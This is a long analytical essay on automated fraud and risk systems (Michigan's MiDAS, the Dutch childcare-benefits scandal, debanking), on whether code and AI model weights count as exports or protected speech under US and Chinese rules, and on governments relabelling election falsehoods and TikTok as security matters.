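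The customer may not know which model the bank used. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, so the customer could not sue under it to find out, and the bank usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. US federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they cut off someone's credit, whichever model they used, but it does not normally cover a frozen deposit account. If the bank has reported the customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering, both American and European law forbid it to disclose the report to the customer.

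### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Employers reported earnings by quarter, so the system sometimes spread a person's pay evenly over 13 weeks, including weeks when that person had been out of work and had correctly claimed benefits. It then treated the mismatch as a sign of fraud.

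MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding a job. If a claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. It collected the money by seizing wages and tax refunds, which was how some people first learned of the accusation.

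After lawsuits and pressure from Congress, the agency checked its own findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It first reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and reversed 93% of them. In August 2017 it published results for a larger set:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

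This is unusually good evidence of precision because the agency re-examined all the findings in the set, not just those that people appealed. It also had a strong incentive to keep reversals low. Some of the claimants it cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. The table doesn't show how much human review helped, since the agency hadn't assigned cases to the two groups at random. But a 44% error rate is strong evidence that adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee accuracy.

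The claimants relied mainly on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let claims against some agency employees proceed on that ground. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. These protections applied because a government was acting, so a private bank that froze accounts with an equally bad model would not have violated anyone's right to due process.

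The EU's guidelines would make a system like MiDAS high-risk under point 5(a). Colorado's new law covers public benefits, but its exclusion for fraud prevention might well exempt such a system.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, found that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

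After a review, a parent who had failed to document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

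The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, but it is harder to use as evidence about models than MiDAS is. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for the Dutch model, and officials opened many investigations without it, for example by treating every client of a suspect childminding agency as a possible fraudster. The all-or-nothing rule would have been just as harsh on parents picked at random. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children from affected families whom the authorities placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. Its later comparison with similar families did not establish that the affair caused more such placements.

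European data-protection law binds public bodies as well as companies, so here the privacy regulator could act. It found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and in December 2021 it fined the authority €2.75 million. Fighting fraud was no defence, because the authority didn't need nationality data in that form to detect it. The parents' cases were decided mainly under administrative law, which requires the state to act proportionately. For years, the courts that could have enforced that requirement sided with the tax authority.

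### The dispute over "debanking"

American banks have faced a different accusation, that their risk controls penalise customers for their opinions. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It requires banks to base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

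According to the order, after the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021, federal officials encouraged banks to look for customers who had shopped at certain outdoor-goods stores or whose payments mentioned terms such as "Trump" or "MAGA". A filter that flags a payment because of a political slogan depends on the content of speech, though investigators would describe this as a search for violent extremists. It would also flag a very large number of people who had done nothing illegal for each attacker it found.

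The order also directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that doing business with a customer will damage a bank's standing. It is much easier to abuse than fraud or credit risk, since a customer can harm a bank's reputation merely by holding unpopular views. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had urged banks and insurers to weigh the reputational risks of dealing with gun-rights groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

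Banks replied that they have every reason to keep profitable customers and that regulators caused many of the closures. In a joint statement on the order, their trade associations blamed overreaching supervision and unclear rules. When Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion in January 2026 over the closure of his accounts, the bank denied closing accounts for political or religious reasons and said it closes them when they create legal or regulatory risk. Banks also point out that they sometimes cannot defend a closure in public because suspicious-activity reports are secret.

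Both sides have some evidence. In early 2025 Reuters searched more than 8,000 complaints about closed accounts in a federal database and found only 35 that used words such as "politics", "religion" or "conservative". This suggests that customers rarely blame politics, but those who never learn why a bank closed their account can't report a political motive. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Those findings are good evidence of policies against whole sectors, but they don't show that banks' fraud models penalised individual customers for their opinions.

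The First Amendment does not oblige a private bank to serve people whose views it dislikes, and the main federal law against discrimination in lending covers religion but not politics. The order therefore relies mostly on supervision. It directs regulators to look for past debanking and punish it where the law allows, and directs the agency that guarantees small-business loans to have its lenders find and reinstate customers they wrongly turned away. It gives other customers no right to learn why a bank froze their account or to appeal.

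## Code and model weights as exports or as publications

When a developer gives software to people abroad, American law can treat this either as exporting a product with military uses or as publishing information. An exporter may need a government licence and has few ways to challenge a refusal in court, while a publisher ordinarily needs no permission, and judges distrust laws that require it. In the 1990s, courts had to weigh both descriptions for encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The same question now arises for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that largely determine how it behaves.

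### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption under the same rules as weapons. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether those rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five of the book contains source code, the human-readable text of a program, for several encryption methods. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its authority. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department designated the diskette a "defense article", as the federal district court in Washington recounts in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

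The government's lawyers conceded that somebody could eventually use the printed code to encrypt messages, but they argued that a diskette was much easier to use. A reader of the book had to type in the code, or scan it and correct the errors. That work would deter a casual user but hardly a foreign intelligence service. The source code for the encryption program PGP left the United States legally as printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned them and rebuilt the working software.

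Karn lost. A statute barred the court from reviewing the designation. On the First Amendment claim, the judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction. While Karn appealed, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. In his order, Clinton said that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. The new rules still restricted code on a disk or a website but not the same code in print. The appeals court sent Karn's case back because of the change, and no appeals court ruled on his First Amendment claim.

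Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, which turned a hash function into an encryption system. Hash functions generally needed no export licence, but encryption did. Bernstein wanted to publish his source code and discuss it with other researchers, but the State Department classed Snuffle as a munition.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The majority held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that it was unlawful because it set no deadlines or clear standards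 for officials. The majority limited its reasoning to source code as cryptographers use it and gave no opinion on object code, the version that computers run and people can't easily read. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

The decision is not precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the court sent the case back. Bernstein filed a new complaint arguing that the revised rules were still too burdensome, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. His suit ended in 2003 without restoring the earlier ruling.

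Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials decided that four of his programs needed a licence, and that he could export the first chapter of his textbook freely in print but might need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge found encryption source code insufficiently expressive for First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court acknowledged that code also does things, but thought this should affect how strictly judges review a restriction, not whether they review it. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without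 deciding whether the export rules would pass.

None of the three plaintiffs obtained a lasting judgment against the licensing of encryption code. Camp's *Code as Speech*, written while all three cases were open, describes the courts as split. The government settled most of the practical dispute itself in 2000, when it let people post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified officials. The lawsuits probably contributed to that change, but so did software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors.

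### Code that acts when it runs

The best argument against treating all code as speech is that running a program can have effects that a pamphlet can't. Orin Kerr, a law professor, points out that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. The Third Circuit relied on Kerr's argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) and added that a law against distributing ransomware doesn't automatically become unconstitutional just because ransomware is written in a programming language.

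In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York tried to separate code's effects from its ideas. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. The court's analysis depended on who receives the code:

- A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.
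- A program's messages to its user may or may not be. The court had earlier denied protection to software that told commodity traders when to buy and sell, because the seller expected customers to follow the signals mechanically.
- Code that one programmer shares with another is speech, whether it is source code or object code, because a trained person can learn from it.

Corley's posting fell into the last group, so the court reviewed the ban under intermediate scrutiny. It upheld the ban because Congress had targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs, not what a reader might learn from it. Corley had to take the code down even though the court recognized it as speech.

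Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department first treated the files as weapons exports in 2013, and the company spent years fighting federal and state officials. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

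On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit. It agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. It rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task by itself, as a program can. It considered code closer to aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as technical tools even though they contain information. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) interprets the opinion as a five-factor test in which judges must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

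The court never applied this test to the gun files because Defense Distributed had not explained which files could drive a printer or what ideas they conveyed. Its list of file types included text files about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute plainly didn't reach. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, and it declined. The decision leaves open whether a well-documented claim about printable guns would succeed. But it requires the publisher to show that the particular use of the code is expressive before the government has to justify the restriction. Under *Junger*, a restriction on source code triggers intermediate scrutiny, so the government must justify it from the start.

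Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the justices requested a response on 24 September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

### Why publication is the dividing line

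Karn was free to export the book because American export rules exclude published information. The Commerce Department's current rules count software or technology as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, bookshops, open conferences or public websites qualifies. With a few exceptions, the department has no licensing authority over published material, regardless of what the material can do.

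Suppose a company in California needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send a file to a foreign customer. Emailing the file to one engineer in Shanghai without a licence is a crime. But if the company lawfully posts the same file on a public website, that engineer and everyone else in China can download it. The exclusion for published information therefore allows the widest disclosure without a licence. One sensible reason for the exclusion is that export controls are meant to keep foreign rivals from getting something they don't already have, and a licence protects little once information is public. Another is that it spares officials from deciding which scientific papers may be published, a power that would invite the kind of First Amendment challenge Bernstein nearly won.

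Code and model weights that count as published fall outside the Commerce Department's export licensing system. A company that is refused an export licence mainly has to appeal within the department, because Congress exempted most of its export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency, including the usual forms of judicial review. Constitutional claims remain possible.

The words "without restrictions" could matter for AI because developers often release weights under terms that forbid certain uses. Those terms probably don't prevent a release from counting as published, because anyone can still obtain and share the file. A licence that forbade people to pass on copies would be a harder case.

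Commerce has also made exceptions to the exclusion for published material where it thinks a file works too much like a product. Since 2020 it has controlled files posted online that are ready to insert into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun, but not printed descriptions of the same gun. This is the same distinction as between Karn's book and his diskette, with ease of use as the test. It shows that the exclusion is a policy the department can narrow by regulation. A court might stop it from going too far, but only under the First Amendment.

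### The control on closed weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined new limits on chip exports with a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Developers keep closed weights private, and customers can typically use the model only through a website or programming interface.

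Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the control required a licence to send a model's weights anywhere in the world if the model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. There were exceptions for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt because they count as published. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that controlling it would be pointless. A single open release could therefore remove other companies' less capable closed models from the control.

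The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also dealt with rented computing power. A cloud provider might train a large model for a foreign customer and then hand over the weights, so the rule added training such models for certain foreign-owned customers to its list of warning signs.

The threshold had a legal advantage because it depended on how much computation a developer performed, not on the content of the model's output. Together with the exemption for open weights, this left little basis for a First Amendment challenge. But the exemption weakened the control as a security measure. Someone who steals or buys closed weights gets one copy, while a developer who publishes equally capable weights gives them to every adversary at once and cannot take them back.

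Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, though people often date its rescission from that announcement. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the instruction not to enforce was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the weights control remained legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. Commerce had imposed the control without prior public comment and then suspended it by press release, leaving exporters unsure what the law required.

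The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when Commerce formally removed the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the list entry for model weights is gone. No American export rule now applies specifically to model weights. General restrictions can still apply to closed weights, for example if a company sends them to a blacklisted firm or for use in a weapons programme. Open weights remain outside the rules because they count as published material.

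The federal government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models also reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This exemption is harder to defend than the one in export law. An export licence does little once a file is public, but a safety review happens before release, when it can do the most good because the model can't be recalled afterwards.

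### Are weights speech?

If the government did require a licence to publish weights, the courts would have to decide whether the developer was speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear. The case for speech goes roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment covers creating and sharing information, including in forms that only specialists understand.
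2. Weights contain information that a model has extracted from its training data, and researchers study, compare and modify them.
3. A developer who publishes weights is therefore communicating with other researchers, much as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle.
4. A rule that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint, so it needs at least clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a court.

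The opposing case starts from how people use weights:

1. Whether the First Amendment covers code depends on its actual use, and a mere capacity to convey something is not enough.
2. Weights are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts automatically. No person composes them, and no person can read them as text.
3. Most people who download weights run them and never study them.
4. The government worries about what the model can do when it runs, so a restriction on weights regulates a product.

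The opening premises conflict on the law, so the answer could depend on where the developer sues. *Junger* supports the broad premise, and the Third Circuit supports the narrow one. In a 2011 case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, but the Third Circuit read that remark as a side comment rather than part of the ruling.

Weights look more like object code than like the source code in *Bernstein* because they are hard to read. They are even harder to read than object code, which a programmer can trace step by step. But researchers have learned to identify some of the concepts that parts of a network represent, and they need the weights to do it. *Corley* would probably give some protection to researchers who share weights for this work, because it covered object code shared between programmers. The objection that no human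 wrote each number is weaker, since nobody draws each dot in a photograph either, and developers choose the training data and much of how the model behaves.

The claim about how people use weights is probably true of most downloads, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a researcher and a company that wants a cheap customer-service bot can use the same file. A court could protect the researcher's use and still uphold the rule, as the *Corley* court did. Defense Distributed argued that its files were "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. Weights also need separate software to produce anything. The Third Circuit did not rule on the argument, but *Corley* suggests it would probably fail, since DeCSS was no less functional because a person had to take a small extra step.

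The claim that regulators care only about function is hardest to defend for language models. DeCSS decrypts DVDs and a gun file directs a 3D printer, but a language model's main function is to produce language. If officials restrict a model because it can break into computer networks by itself, they are regulating something close to a tool. If they restrict it because it writes persuasive propaganda, they are concerned with what the output says, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. A restriction on a model that explains how to make a pathogen falls between these two cases. The functional argument is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others, even when they come from the same weights.

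Vagle argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This seems right, because the safeguards are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole regime. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, to go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove there that the film was unprotected. An agency reviewing weights would need more time than a film censor, and some of its evidence would be classified, but it could still give reasons and meet a deadline. No procedure can fix a wrong approval, however, because a model cannot be recalled once it is published.

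Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights when they publish them. The most obvious chokepoint is the hardware that developers need to train and run models.

### Rented chips

American law already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China. Those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, because the chips were never shipped to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China,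 Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials decide case by case. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That many chips, running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the old weights control. The limit therefore covers not only companies that train the largest models but also those that adapt smaller models or run finished ones for customers. The Bureau says it intends to cover both training and running advanced models.

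The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online shops and social networks, because they supposedly "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese company may therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which videos people see, but its data centre needs a licence if the company uses the same chips to train a chatbot. The licence requirement depends on the system's function and hardly at all on its technique, since both kinds of system may be large neural networks. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the government's warning about covert manipulation in the TikTok case, or with the Bureau's inclusion of "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule.

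A rule about chips largely avoids the argument over speech because it restricts hardware, applies regardless of what a model outputs, and targets foreign companies, which have no First Amendment rights when they operate abroad. The main burden falls on data centres and chip sellers, which must now investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster warn that the Bureau made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese companies were legal. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

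### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

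The two systems compare as follows.

| | United States, now | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing new weights for anyone to download | No export licence | Simplified licensing |
| Downloading weights that are already public | No export licence | Exempt |
| Sending private weights to a foreign customer | Licence for restricted recipients or uses | Licence if the technology is on the list |
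| Using a model through a website or interface | Generally not an export of the model | Exempt |

Neither government restricts ordinary remote use of a model, which makes sense on security grounds. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, and keep control of the weights. The American chip rule does restrict one form of remote access, the rental of chips, because the customer can use them to train or run any model.

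The systems differ most over a new open release. An American developer can publish its weights without asking anyone, because publication takes them outside export law. The Chinese exemption covers only what is already public, so a lab that wants to release a new model on the restricted list would apparently need approval first, even if approval were easy to get. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think people overreacted to the draft because it would set up automatic approvals for open-source technology. They also report a view that the ministry mainly wants to stop sales of Chinese AI companies, such as the startup Manus, to Western buyers. Others, they note, see a framework that Beijing could later use to control its AI industry. That worry is reasonable even if the draft is mild today, because a government that approves every release automatically can stop doing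 so without a new law. An American administration that wanted the same power over publication would have to narrow the exclusion and then defend the change in court against a developer making Bernstein's argument.

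## Governments that move a matter from one label to the other

A government can change the label on work it already does, or on a matter it wants to control. A cybersecurity agency may start to treat false claims about voting as a threat to infrastructure, or an institute that tests AI models may drop bias from its remit when it puts "security" in its name. For oversight, it matters whether the name, the government's powers or the courts' scrutiny of those powers changed, and who could contest the change. These often do not change together. Officials sometimes change only the name, and sometimes gain influence without any formal change.

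### Election falsehoods as an infrastructure problem

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to help protect systems the country depends on, such as power grids and water plants. The agency had an accepted reason to work on elections because the Department of Homeland Security had designated voting machines and voter databases as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian hackers probed state election systems. The designation gave state officials priority for federal help, which they could decline.

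During the 2020 election, CISA extended this work from voting machines to what people said about voting. Its staff called one part of the new work "switchboarding". A county official who saw a post with the wrong voting date, for example, could report it to CISA, which forwarded the report to the social network. The network then decided under its own rules whether to remove the post. CISA typically told the company by email that the agency would neither reward nor punish it for its decision.

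In November 2021 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told a conference that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", and argued for building resilience to misinformation. Her statement comes close to the speech act that securitization theory describes, but it had no legal force. The government recognises sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, and people's beliefs are not among them. CISA could not order a platform to remove a post before or after the speech.

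Critics had good reason to worry about how far the idea would extend, because almost any statement can affect what people believe, while an engineer can list the parts of a voting machine. CISA also used the term "malinformation", which it defined as information "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". Applying that definition requires an official to judge whether somebody presented true facts fairly, which is much closer to an editor's work than to a malware analyst's. Critics added that a federal agency's request always differs somewhat from an ordinary user report, because the same government can investigate, sue and regulate the company that receives it.

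Easterly said the agency "does not and has never censored speech" and that its mission was to reduce risk to critical infrastructure while protecting civil liberties, according to ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute*. This defence is convincing for wrong voting dates, since county officials know the right date and anyone can check it. It is much less convincing for disputed claims about fraud or a candidate's conduct, where the agency has no special knowledge and the government may have a political interest in the answer.

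### The challenge in Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued in 2022, accusing the White House, CISA and other agencies of "jawboning", which the Congressional Research Service's *Louisiana Court Rules on Government Communications with Social Media Companies* explains as informal pressure on a private company to restrict speech. The individuals included three doctors and the publisher of a news website (Bomboy, 2024, *The Supreme Court rules on the government pressuring websites to moderate content*). A social network may remove a post for its own reasons, but it may be acting for the state if officials coerced it.

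Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, issued a broad injunction in July 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed it and at first found that CISA had not coerced anyone. A few weeks later the judges reissued their opinion with the opposite result for CISA. They wrote that CISA had pushed platforms towards stricter policies and had told them whether the posts it flagged were true, but they did not explain why they had changed their decision. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings* criticises them for this omission.

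In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the injunction by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a real stake in the case. It did not decide whether any agency had broken the law. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably suffer harm in future, that the agencies they sued would cause it, and that a court order would prevent it.

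The plaintiffs' main obstacle was proving causation, because the platforms had their own rules on election and health claims and had often enforced them before any official contacted them. A plaintiff therefore had to show that one agency's pressure on one platform led that platform to restrict the plaintiff's own posts. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no such "concrete link". CISA had also stopped forwarding reports by the 2022 election, which made future harm harder to prove. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the evidence was sufficient, but he focused on White House pressure on Facebook over COVID-19, not on CISA.

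The majority's reasoning is sound as a rule about evidence, but it leaves ordinary users with little recourse. When a platform removed a post that CISA had forwarded, the user might receive a notice that cited the platform's rules and didn't mention the agency. Most users would therefore not know that the agency was involved. The ruling also left open whether calling the work infrastructure protection makes any legal difference. It probably doesn't, because in the National Rifle Association's case against a New York regulator, decided four weeks earlier, the Court had asked whether officials threatened a company to suppress speech, regardless of what they were supposed to regulate.

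Political pressure and the lawsuit changed the agencies' behaviour before the Supreme Court ruled. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved a new board on disinformation within weeks. The FBI stopped sharing information about foreign influence campaigns with platforms after Doughty's injunction, according to Michigan Public (2024). CISA said it had no contact with any social media company on Election Day in 2023. These changes also affected work that few critics had opposed, such as warnings about foreign governments' fake accounts.

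### The 2026 consent decree

The case returned to Doughty's court, and the defendants came under new leadership in January 2025. On his first day in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censorship "under the guise of combatting 'misinformation'". Two of the original plaintiffs later left the lawsuit because they had taken jobs in the departments they were suing. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health.

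In March 2026 the parties agreed to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. Its main terms are narrow:

- For ten years, CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may not threaten to punish a platform unless it suppresses protected speech. They also may not direct or veto its moderation decisions.
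- The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts, and only on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
- The agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, provided they attach no threat.
- Only the parties can enforce the decree, and they must first give the agency at least 15 business days to correct a violation. The judge can then order it to withdraw a statement but cannot award damages.

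The parties also agreed that labels such as "misinformation" do not remove constitutional protection from speech, which was already the law. Conversely, the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) cites a 1968 ruling that conduct does not become speech just because a person intends it to express an idea.

Another clause preserves the government's authority to investigate and prosecute crimes and "threats to the United States' national security". The decree therefore gives one set of labels no effect but lets another set keep some. The clause does not authorise officials to threaten platforms, but a future administration could cite it when describing contact with a platform as part of a security investigation.

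The decree is weak evidence that CISA acted unlawfully, because it contains no such admission and the officials who signed it worked for a president who already agreed with the plaintiffs. It gives no rights to people outside the lawsuit. If CISA flagged someone else's post, that person would have the same difficulty establishing standing that the plaintiffs had in 2024.

### TikTok and a law with two justifications

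CISA's phrase had no basis in statute, but the label Congress attached to TikTok had immediate legal consequences. The 2024 law made it illegal to distribute or maintain a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States, and named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, as covered. The president can add other apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls the company and the president finds a significant threat to national security. The president must first give public notice and report to Congress.

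The government's data argument was that TikTok could collect a range of user data, including locations, private messages and contact lists. Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over this data, and officials feared that China would use it for blackmail or espionage. The manipulation argument was that China could make ByteDance secretly alter the recommendation algorithm.

The manipulation argument is harder to defend under the First Amendment because choosing what appears in a feed can be protected editorial judgment. The government replied that it objected to a hostile state's hidden control, not to any particular message. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). Ginsburg's majority opinion found both of the government's grounds compelling even under strict scrutiny, while Srinivasan would have applied intermediate scrutiny.

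The U.S. Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny on the strength of the data argument, but it also had to deal with three other points:

- It assumed that the First Amendment applied. The law regulates a company's ownership, but an effective ban would plainly burden users' speech.
- It found the wording content-neutral. The ban depends on who controls TikTok, and TikTok could not escape it by showing different videos.
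- It accepted that Congress could single out one company because of TikTok's scale, the data it collects and its exposure to Chinese control.

TikTok had argued for strict scrutiny, saying Congress would not have passed the law over data concerns alone. The Court found that Congress would have, and this is the most doubtful part of the decision. The justices relied on a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with data, and noted that no legislator appeared to have disputed the data risk. But Mike Gallagher, the bill's lead sponsor, had argued in a November 2023 article that TikTok was shaping young Americans' support for Hamas. The law also forbids TikTok, once sold, to cooperate with ByteDance on "a content recommendation algorithm", and separately bans data-sharing agreements. If data were the only concern, the ban on data-sharing agreements might seem to be enough. The Court answered that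 ByteDance trains the algorithm on American users' data and that the government would struggle to monitor what the companies shared.

Two justices wrote separately. Justice Neil Gorsuch was the only one to discuss the manipulation argument on its merits, and he was glad the Court had not endorsed it: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral but voted to uphold it because he considered the government's interest in protecting data compelling and the alternatives inadequate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied, partly because the law restricts whom TikTok may work with on its algorithm. She joined the rest of the opinion and did not address whether preventing manipulation was a legitimate aim.

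Security cases often involve secret evidence, and the government had filed some that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court said it relied only on the public record, so TikTok could answer everything that counted against it. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice.

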